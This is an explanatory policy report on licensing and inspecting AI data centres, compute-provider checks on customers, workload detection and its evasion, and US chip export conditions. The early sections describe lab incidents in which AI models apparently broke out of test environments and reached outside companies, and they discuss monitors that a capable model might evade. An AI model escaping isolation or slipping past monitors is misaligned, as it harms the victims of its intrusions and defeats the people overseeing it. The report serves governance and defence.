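Within weeks of the incidents, the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had used its new powers under the EU's AI Act to demand information from leading developers, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

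Bloomberg reported that by early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, would confirm only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies.

It isn't clear that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape before release. The Commission may still be able to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. An operating licence would avoid this dispute if its conditions applied to the facility, whatever the developer was using it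 for.

### What an inspector could verify

Isolation is probably the easiest of these measures to put into a licence. An inspector could trace every connection out of a training cluster, then run a harmless test program inside it to see whether the program could reach an outside machine. The licence could also require regular attempts by independent testers to break the isolation, since a developer has an interest in passing its own test. These conditions would have to apply only to a sealed part of the site, because most of a cloud company's other customers need internet access.

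A limit on outgoing data would be less effective at stopping a contained model from breaking into other companies than at preventing theft of its weights. Copying a terabyte of weights takes a high-bandwidth connection, but a few short commands can be enough to break into another company. An inspector would have to check which systems a contained model can contact as well as how much data it can send.

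A halt system is also easy to test by ordering a stop without warning and timing it. But OpenAI, not its compute providers, runs Control Room. A provider could cut the power or the network to a customer's machines, which is cruder but would still work if a model had tampered with the developer's software. It would make sense to require both methods and test them separately.

Monitoring is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI's system examines a model's internal activity, written reasoning and tool use, none of which a provider would normally see, so the developer has to do the monitoring. OpenAI said in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and a developer short of chips would be tempted to monitor less. An inspector could check job records to confirm that the monitors were running everywhere they should be, and could stage a fake violation to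 see how quickly anyone responded. A successful drill would show that the system works for that kind of violation, but a capable model might misbehave in a way the monitors don't recognise.

No inspector can currently certify that a model is aligned. A licence could instead require the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also says that these can't yet be as rigorous as the safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Inspectors would need much more expertise to judge a safety case than to time a switch.

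A licence should also require developers to review their past test records. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company did not find it until late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. A rule to report incidents promptly after discovery would not have helped during those three months, but a compulsory monthly review of test records might have caught the problem in May.

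Annual inspections would be too rare. An inspector who visited OpenAI in early September would have found that it had just paused training, rebuilt its isolation and expanded its monitoring, and might reasonably have renewed the licence, but the next model got online a few weeks later. A research cluster can change every day, unlike aircraft and reactors, which change slowly enough for a certificate to stay roughly accurate between visits. An inspector would therefore need continuing access to the alarm records and would need to test again after each major change.

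## What a compute provider can check about its customers' AI work

The alarm records and test results an inspector would want mostly belong to the developer. A compute provider that rents out its machines sees much less: who pays, how many chips they use, how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them. Heim and colleagues argue that this information is enough for providers to play a useful part in regulation, and assess what providers could do with the tools available in early 2024.

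### Four roles for the provider

In their scheme, the provider is a securer, a record keeper, a verifier and an enforcer.

They rated the first role as feasible only against low-end threats. A provider and customer who both follow good practice are probably safe from opportunistic hackers, but almost certainly not from hackers who work for a state.

Record keeping is much easier than verification. Providers already keep most of the relevant data for billing, maintenance and fraud detection, and they don't have to compare it with what the customer has said. If an AI system caused serious harm, investigators could use these records to find the account that trained it. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. To protect privacy, the provider could contact the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

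A provider can easily slow or pause a customer's work, or close the account, because it controls the machines. Stopping a specific model is harder, since the provider can't tell which of a customer's models is running without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider ordered to stop a dangerous model might have to stop everything the customer runs.

Verification matters most to the customer duty in an operating licence, and it consists of four separate checks.

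| Check | Data it uses | What the provider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, identity documents, bank and tax details, internet addresses | Who will end up using the model |
| Workload classification | Chips ordered, power draw, network traffic, chip activity | What the model can do |
| Compute accounting | Chips and hours, or counters on the chips | How much compute went into any one model |
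| Detailed verification | The customer's code and data | Almost anything, unless the customer gives it access |

### Who the customer is and what it is running

Customers can fake much of the identity data that providers collect. Documents alone are becoming less reliable, since websites were already offering AI-generated photos of fake identity cards in 2024. Heim and colleagues still think identity checks are feasible, because so few customers can afford frontier-scale compute that a provider could investigate each one at length. Banks do something similar with their riskiest customers and may commission an intelligence report on the people behind a company.

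Workload classification means using technical records to tell whether a customer is training a model, running one or doing something else. The crudest method uses only the customer's order. A customer who orders tens of thousands of AI chips on a very fast network is probably planning to train a large model.

A more precise method is to measure how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep its chips steadily busy, pass data between them in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. In interviews, commercial providers said they often collect such measurements already to improve their service. A provider could gather examples of known jobs on each type of cluster it rents out, then use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers would declare what they planned to do, and staff would investigate when the measurements didn't match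 the declaration.

Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a simpler rule in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. The provider estimates a job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines, then compares each estimate with a threshold. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't evade the rule by disguising their training, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that training needs.

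That seems right, but the rule would also catch a lot of innocent work, such as running a popular model, which also takes a huge number of operations. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect only a few companies to need inspecting and consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary inspection.

### Counting the operations

Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer has used. The simplest version needs only the bill. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is about the peak speed of an H100. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the most the developer could have done is:

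20,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

No developer reaches the theoretical maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of that maximum that a job achieves is its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the developer has performed about 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose a duty begins at 10^26 operations. Based on the bill, the developer is more than 50% over the threshold, but based on the more realistic estimate, it is almost 40% under. It would have needed a utilisation of about 64% to reach the threshold.

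The provider could treat the first figure as a reason to ask questions and the second as a possible answer. But the bill doesn't show utilisation, and if the provider accepts the customer's figure, the check depends on the customer's honesty. The provider can get a better estimate from counters on the chips, the flow of data to and from memory, or power draw. Power draw is the roughest of these because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

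A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. An H100 is roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and a provider that can't see the code may not know which the customer is using. Even experts can get quite different answers from similar inputs. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. If each chip's peak speed is taken as 10^15 operations a second, the same number of chips at the same utilisation would take about 57 days.

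Even an exact count of the customer's operations would give only an upper limit on the number used to train any one model. The developer in the example may have spent much of its 90 days on experiments or on running models it had already finished. Based on Egan and Heim's estimate of how much compute goes to experiments, the final training run took between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25 operations, far fewer than the bill implies.

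### Whether the developer ran a safety test

A licence would ideally require the provider to confirm that a developer had tested its model for dangerous abilities, but this is the check providers are least able to make. Testers usually give the model questions or tasks and examine what it does, so the chips are doing inference. Their power draw and network traffic would look much like those of a model answering ordinary users.

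To confirm a test, the provider would have to know that it took place, which model the developer tested and what the result was. Heim and colleagues call this detailed workload verification and concluded that it was impossible without direct access to the customer's code and data. Providers normally look at these only to keep their machines working or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues consider routine access unacceptable, and developers would surely agree, especially those that rent from a competitor.

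A developer could give the provider a test report instead, ideally from an independent tester. But the provider couldn't tell from its own records whether the tested model was the one on its machines. It also couldn't say whether the model had passed, because governments haven't agreed on what counts as a pass.

### Proving facts without revealing the code

Confidential computing might let a developer prove some of these facts without exposing its code or data. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia's H100 and AMD's and Intel's data-centre processors have one, and cloud companies rent out these chips.

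A safety test could work like this:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a test program.
2. The developer loads the program and the model's weights into the sealed environment.
3. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. The program does the same for the weights.
4. The program runs the test, and the hardware signs the score and both fingerprints with a secret key.
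5. The provider checks the signature and confirms that the program is the agreed one. It learns the score but never sees the weights.

This procedure, called attestation, would establish that a particular test ran on a particular model and produced a particular score. Showing that customers were using the same model would require every machine that served it to report the same fingerprint. Any further training would change the fingerprint, so the developer would need to repeat the test. Attestation also can't reveal an untested model that the developer is running elsewhere, or make up for a poor test.

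The basic technology is already sold commercially, but using it for regulation is still mostly at the research stage. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these uses in production. Several groups were building tools to audit finished models, while methods for auditing a training run were less developed. One method for proving what data went into a model required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier, which such proofs are largely meant to avoid. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building what is needed into chips and servers would take two to four years.

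*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could count its own operations, ideally inside a sealed environment so that the operator couldn't alter the total. The H100 already has counters, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that they were meant for debugging and can be accessed through firmware. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model was among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms in that review.

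The sealed environments are also seriously vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published a physical attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestations. With those keys they could forge attestations, and they also defeated Nvidia's confidential computing.

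How far attestations can be trusted depends on who has physical access to the machines. A developer that rents machines in a provider's guarded building can't easily attach equipment to them, so the provider can place some trust in the developer's attestations. But the provider has physical access, so the developer has less reason to believe that its weights are hidden from the provider. A developer that owns the data centre could forge its attestations, so an inspector would need other evidence.

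### Splitting a training run between providers

Each provider counts only the compute it supplies, so a developer might split one training run among several providers, as Egan and Heim feared. Researchers call this compute structuring. The developer could use the providers one after another or all at once.

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold makes it impractical for a developer to avoid detection by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, at 10^26 operations for example, the next will need about 10^27. The developer would need more than ten providers to keep each one's share below the threshold. Few companies can supply a share that large, and the developer would have to use all of them without attracting attention.

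The figure of ten depends on how far the run exceeds the threshold. A developer whose run was only twice the threshold would need three providers. The argument also assumes that the developer has a single identifiable account with each provider and no unmonitored data centre of its own.

Seferis and Fist estimate that fewer than ten companies can host a whole frontier run, but that isn't quite enough of a safeguard either, because each provider in a split run has to supply only a tenth of the total. A company with 20,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days at 40% utilisation. That would be slow, but perhaps not too slow for a developer determined to avoid the rules.

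Seferis and Fist prefer detecting split runs to assuming that splitting is impractical. Providers would report large jobs to a central body, identifying each customer by a code instead of a name. The body would add together jobs that followed one another or exchanged a lot of data, including jobs as small as 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. It would also flag any customer with enough computing power to train a frontier model within three or four years, since a slower developer would fall too far behind to matter.

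Reaching 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations a second, which is roughly the combined peak speed of a thousand H100s. The list of customers to look into could therefore be much longer than Seferis and Fist expect. The scheme also needs competing companies to share information about their customers, and Egan and Heim warned that antitrust law might restrict this.

One acknowledged gap in the detection method is training at sites that barely communicate. In ordinary training, copies of the model exchange updates after every step, so a run split between providers would produce enormous traffic. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before combining the results, which cuts the traffic by a factor of about 500. Seferis and Fist said that the remaining traffic would still be large and would come at regular intervals, and that experiments with these methods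 had used only four servers with eight chips each.

Developers have since gone well beyond that. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reported that OpenAI and Google had trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper also found that work on customer checks and monitoring was not keeping pace.

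Google DeepMind (2026) announced in April that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the method. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and sends pieces of it to a central system, which combines them without waiting for groups that are slow or broken. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The team simulated failures in a system of up to 2.4 million chips, but its real experiments used only about a thousand.

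A thousand chips is still far from a frontier cluster. Google also had no reason to hide anything, and a provider can fairly easily recognise a run spread across its own data centres. Splitting a frontier run between rival companies would be harder, and their data centres would still have to exchange data. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which would take almost an hour to send at 5 gigabits a second. A provider that meters outgoing data would probably notice repeated transfers of that size, but it would need other providers' records to find the rest of the run.

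### What a count of training compute misses

Better algorithms may weaken the splitting argument more than better networking does. Seferis and Fist cite an older estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued and the threshold stayed at 10^26 operations, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would soon be much easier to train unnoticed.

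| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Fewest providers needed to stay under 10^26 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 11 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1 |

After three years, the developer would not need to split the run. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more customers, most of them harmless.

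A threshold for the main training run also misses much of what happens afterwards. Reinforcement learning can make a model considerably more capable, and it involves a lot of inference because the model attempts a task many times before the training process adjusts its weights. A provider could easily mistake some of this inference for ordinary use. Kryś and colleagues think this later training is particularly easy to spread across distant machines because it can work with little communication between them.

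Some dangerous changes to a model take hardly any compute. Seferis and Fist cite research in which people cheaply removed the safety training from a model with public weights. A provider would have no reason to pick out such a job from thousands of other small ones.

Providers also cannot fully check how customers run models. Heim and colleagues treat the compute a customer spends on inference as a rough guide to how many copies of a model are working and how fast, which could matter a great deal if the model is dangerous. But *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small deployments in different places might together rival one frontier deployment, even if each were too small to detect. Each provider would see only the deployments it hosts.

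Kryś and colleagues still expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, because the new training methods change where developers can use compute but don't reduce how much they need. A provider that measures its customers' compute use is therefore likely to identify the largest developers, but low use is poor evidence that a customer's model is safe.

### How accurate workload classification is

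For several years the main evidence on workload classification came from a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing centre. Classifiers trained on it reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centres, because researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on only a few types of machine. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguised their work.

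Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June 2026, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine measurements a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from Nvidia chips during 1,404 runs of different programs. Their classifier correctly judged whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

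They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy against types of disguise that were missing from its training data. Accuracy was lowest, between 43% and 87%, against disguises from an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Excluding these attacks, the average was 95.2%. Disguised training on several chips at once was easier to detect, with accuracy of 99.6% or better, but the largest machines in the study had only eight chips.

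A false-alarm rate of 3% would be unworkable if a provider checked every customer. Suppose the provider has 10,000 jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and the rate applies to whole jobs. It would get about 300 false alarms along with the ten real ones. If it first excluded every customer too small to train a frontier model, leaving 100 jobs, it would get about three false alarms.

The measurements are also only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. A provider can usually take them itself, but some customers rent "bare metal" servers and control all the software on them. A developer that owns its data centre could send an inspector false readings, or a recording of harmless work. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware in that case.

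Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 instead of relying on software. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, each of which slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. They tested whether a classifier could catch each disguise after being trained only on the other three. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect a distinctive moment in training raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. These results all come from a single chip, and a real inspector would need probes on many chips, with protection against tampering.

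A meter for the whole building would be easier to install. A large training run alternates between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, so its power use rises and falls in a pattern the meter could detect. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings.

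In the tests, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of those recordings. But over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to get the same result.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they acknowledge that other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Their simulated building was also unusually simple, because one job accounted for 90% of the peak power for AI work. The power use of a cloud data centre with many customers would probably be harder to interpret.

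## US chip export approvals that depend on how a data centre is run

A government can pass a law requiring data centres in its own country to admit inspectors, for example to attach a meter to the power supply. To get the same access abroad, it has to bargain. The United States has unusual bargaining power because its export law covers nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

US export controls can also cover chips made in Taiwan. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, BIS can control a chip made abroad if the manufacturer used certain US technology or software, or factory equipment derived from them. When a foreign operator needs a licence for such chips, BIS can first ask for promises about guards, customers and inspections. If the operator breaks a promise, BIS can refuse the next shipment. The United States can therefore use export licences to impose some of the conditions of an operating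 licence, even on data centres it has no power to license.

### The 2024 programme for trusted data centres

In October 2024 BIS created a standing programme of this kind, Data Center Validated End User. A validated end user is a foreign facility that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled goods, so its suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. BIS already ran a version for companies in China and India. The data centre version was open to operators in any country where advanced chip imports from the US needed a licence, except China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

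According to the rule on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, an applicant had to give BIS:

- its physical security arrangements, and its rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines
- a cybersecurity plan that complied with the relevant NIST standards, with plans for logging activity and reporting incidents
- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this
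- an estimate of how much compute each type of use would need
- any business ties to organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists

The applicant also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials, who would check for missing chips and misuse of the computing power. Its own government had to assure the United States that the technology would stay safe and secure. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would then assess the application together.

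An approval letter would set conditions for the particular facility. One of BIS's examples was a promise not to supply more than a set amount of computing power to certain countries or companies. BIS could not easily have imposed this limit directly, because it had held since 2009 that supplying computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But it could refuse to let an operator buy the machines unless the operator agreed not to rent them to particular customers. (A rule of November 2026 now restricts some of this rental directly.)

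Approved data centres would report to BIS every six months on their chips, their customers and what each customer was doing. BIS could suspend or revoke all or part of an approval.

This approval comes close to the operating licence that Microsoft had proposed, but a data centre could operate without it. An operator that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary export licences. If BIS stopped requiring a licence for a particular chip, the data centre would also no longer have to meet the conditions attached to it. Export law has no reason to control goods that are no longer sensitive, but a data centre full of older chips can still hold valuable model weights.

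The application also contained nothing about whether customers tested their models for dangerous abilities. BIS wanted to know who the customers were and how much compute they used.

BIS expected ten applications and estimated that the paperwork for each would take 29.4 minutes. It took that figure from its general licence forms, and it was too low for anyone who had to attach a cybersecurity plan. It is unclear whether BIS approved any data centre. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2025) examined four large AI projects in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, all likely candidates for approval, and found no public report that any had been approved. The programme was only three and a half months old when BIS rewrote it.

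### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made those changes in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which appeared five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country, but eased or tightened that requirement depending on where the buyer was.

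AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the text, lists the United States and 18 partners in the top tier, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could receive chips in any of them after signing a certificate. BIS would normally refuse exports to the bottom tier, which included China, Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes. All other countries were in the middle tier, where BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and then refuse them.

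BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Route for chips to a middle-tier country | Limit | Roughly in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer | 1,700 |
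| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the whole country over 2025–2027, or up to double if its government gave assurances | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP for each company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company |

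Universal approval was for companies based in top-tier countries, such as Microsoft or Google. A single approval let them build in any country outside the bottom tier if they gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. National approval was open to companies from middle-tier countries, but they needed a separate approval for each country, and their government needed an arrangement with the US government.

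The rule offered middle-tier operators a large reward for good security. By 2027, a single company with national approval could have installed more than six times as many chips in a country as all the buyers there with ordinary licences combined, unless that country's government had negotiated a higher cap. The approved company's chips also didn't count towards the country's cap. A licensing scheme could similarly let better-protected facilities grow larger.

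If one firm owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval, whereas BIS's January 2024 cloud proposal could leave the owner out.

### What an approved data centre would have had to do

The AI Diffusion Rule set a security standard, whereas the 2024 programme had asked applicants to describe their security. A data centre had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for the unclassified cloud services it buys, plus nine more controls from the NIST catalogue. A private assessor accredited by FedRAMP had to confirm this every year. The server area could not have windows, and the operator needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

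Employees had to pass background checks to enter unescorted, and the operator had to run a programme to detect insider threats. It also had to track chips in transit, report any theft or tampering within 30 days, and give BIS a count of its chips twice a year.

The operator also had to store the weights of the most advanced closed models on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface to the model. For a one-terabyte model, this applied to any connection faster than about half a megabit a second. These measures look closer to RAND's level three than to level five.

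The customer conditions were mainly about nationality. An approved operator needed permission from BIS to train one of these advanced models outside the top tier, or to rent compute to a customer based elsewhere for that purpose. It could still run models for such customers without permission. Operators also had to make sure that nobody used their chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

National validated end users had to give BIS a list of their customers, but universal ones did not. So BIS would have received the least information about the customers of the large American cloud companies, which supply many of the leading developers. The conditions also exempted any model whose weights the developer published on purpose, so a developer could have published the weights of a dangerous model without breaking the conditions.

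### A rule that BIS never enforced

Nvidia was the most prominent company to oppose the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. The rule's caps limited how many chips Nvidia could sell, which gave it a commercial reason to object. American cloud companies faced limits on how much of their own computing power they could install abroad.

US allies also objected. The top tier included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, which put Poland and Portugal in the same group as countries with no US alliance. A company could build freely in Germany but would face a cap in Poland, although both are in the EU's single market.

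In May 2025, just before the main requirements were due to begin, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The diplomatic objection would not apply to an operating licence that judged every facility by the same standard, wherever its owner was based. The objection about innovation might still apply, because someone would have to pay for the guards and annual audits.

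The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that BIS never enforced the rule. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure whether the parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter that welcomed the repeal, reports that BIS removed the validated end user framework for data centres at the same time.

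Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The United States can therefore still attach conditions to chips, but it has given up the most detailed public list of what those conditions should be. Nobody found out how well that list would have worked, because BIS abandoned the rule containing it eight months before the January 2026 deadline for the core security measures.

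### Microsoft's chips in the United Arab Emirates

Microsoft has accepted such conditions to send advanced chips to the UAE. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, the country's leading AI company, and received a board seat. US officials worried about G42's past ties to Huawei and other Chinese firms, so Microsoft and G42 signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42, though both governments contributed to the negotiations. The companies have not published the text, but Chavez pieced together the main terms from public statements. Microsoft and G42 promised to obey US export law, raise their security standards and keep the technology from anyone who shouldn't have it. G42 would check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese entities. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault",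 which would separate the chips and model weights from the rest of the building physically and in software.

The US government approved a shipment of advanced chips in September 2024 but restricted who could use them and for what. Microsoft runs its own cloud in a building provided by G42, so an American company controls the machines.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country. New licences in September 2025 allowed the equivalent of another 60,400, as much newer GB300 chips. The A100 is an older chip with roughly a third of the H100's TPP. If Microsoft used TPP to calculate these equivalents, the total is about 26,000 H100s, or about half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the whole country receive under ordinary licences.

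A joint committee of the two companies is supposed to meet every quarter to check that both are keeping to the agreement. If G42 breaks it, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of relying on a UAE court. BIS oversees the export licences, but the committee checks compliance first, and there G42 helps to assess itself and Microsoft assesses a company it partly owns. Microsoft has a strong reason to be careful, because it could lose future licences over a serious breach, but it also has a reason to settle minor breaches quietly.

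The AI Diffusion Rule would have given this role to an accredited outside assessor, while the 2024 programme relied on US officials. An operating licence would need accredited outside assessors, officials or both.

The agreement also covers only part of G42's business. It appears to exclude projects that use other companies' technology, and some that use Microsoft's technology but aren't run by Microsoft. This gap could become important because the UAE plans to expand far beyond Microsoft's site. Under a preliminary 2025 deal with the United States, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. G42 would run about 100,000 of these, and American companies the rest. Chavez expected the licences to bar Chinese technology and personnel and to give the United States inspection rights, but the two governments were still negotiating the details in October 2025.

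### One data centre with two licences

To see how export and operating licences could fit together, suppose a company wants to build a data centre with 20,000 H100s in a Gulf state that has introduced operating licences for large AI data centres. The company also needs an export licence from BIS. It plans to rent most of the chips to a foreign AI developer and the rest to local banks and hospitals.

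The operator applies to BIS first because it needs the chips before it can run the data centre. BIS examines the owners, the proposed customers and the security plan, and consults other US departments. It then licenses 10,000 chips and says it will consider the rest in a year. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, licences for these chips would similarly have generally lasted one year and covered only the quantity on the purchase order. Smaller deliveries give BIS more chances to check that the operator is keeping its promises.

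The host country's regulator inspects the finished data centre before the company switches on the machines. It tries to break into the network, orders a halt without warning and times the response. It also asks for evidence that the developer meets the safety standard the licence specifies.

| Question | BIS | Operating regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data centre? | Looks for ties to embargoed countries and their armed forces | Looks for an owner able to pay for security and answer for failures |
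| Are all the chips there? | Counts them to detect smuggling | Uses the count to estimate how large a model the site could train |
| Is the building secure? | Checks before approving shipments, and during on-site reviews | Checks before opening, and repeatedly afterwards |
| Who are the customers? | Looks for banned countries and organisations | Looks for developers of advanced models |
| Can a model under test reach the internet? | Has no particular reason to ask | Tests the isolation |
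| Has the developer met a safety standard? | Does not ask | Checks the evidence |

The two authorities could share much of this work. One outside audit could cover the building's security for both, and one list of serial numbers could serve as the chip count. The operator would save money, and the authorities would be more likely to notice if it told them different things.

Customer information would be harder to share. BIS may suspect a customer because of secret intelligence that it can't pass on. The host country may not want to tell the US which of its ministries and banks use the data centre, and its privacy law might forbid it. The authorities could instead share only their conclusions, such as whether and when a customer passed a check.

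Suppose BIS then discovers that the company has rented machines to a banned customer. It cancels the second shipment, but the first 10,000 chips are already installed and keep working. If 5% of them fail each year, about 8,600 will still be running after three years. BIS could seek penalties under US law or blacklist the company, but neither step would switch off those chips. The threat to withhold chips therefore works best on an operator that still wants to grow.

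The operating regulator can act on the same day. If a model breaks out of its test environment, for example, the regulator can suspend the licence for the part of the site where the developer trains its models. Those machines then have to stop, while banks and hospitals keep using the other part. If the operator ignores the order, the regulator can send police or have the power company disconnect the site, neither of which BIS could do in a foreign country.

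It would make sense for BIS to require a valid operating licence as a condition of export, so that suspending the licence also paused further shipments. But losing export approval should not automatically suspend the operating licence, because a diplomatic dispute could then close a data centre that is still secure. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, a company with national approval could have lost it if either government had ended the arrangement between them, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

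The export licence would remain useful even if the host country had a good regulator. The UAE effectively controls G42, so a UAE regulator that suspended one of G42's sites would be acting against its own government's investment. BIS would face less pressure to overlook a violation there, although it might face the same pressure if the operator were American.

### The limits of chip supply as leverage

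The largest gap is inside the United States. A data centre in Texas needs no export licence for its chips, so BIS cannot use a licence to demand better security or a customer list. The drafters of the AI Diffusion Rule recognised this imbalance when they let approved data centres abroad run models for customers. They would have restricted this only if the United States also restricted it at home.

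Congress would have to pass a law to license domestic data centres. Until it did, foreign governments could reasonably ask why their operators should accept inspections that American operators do not face.

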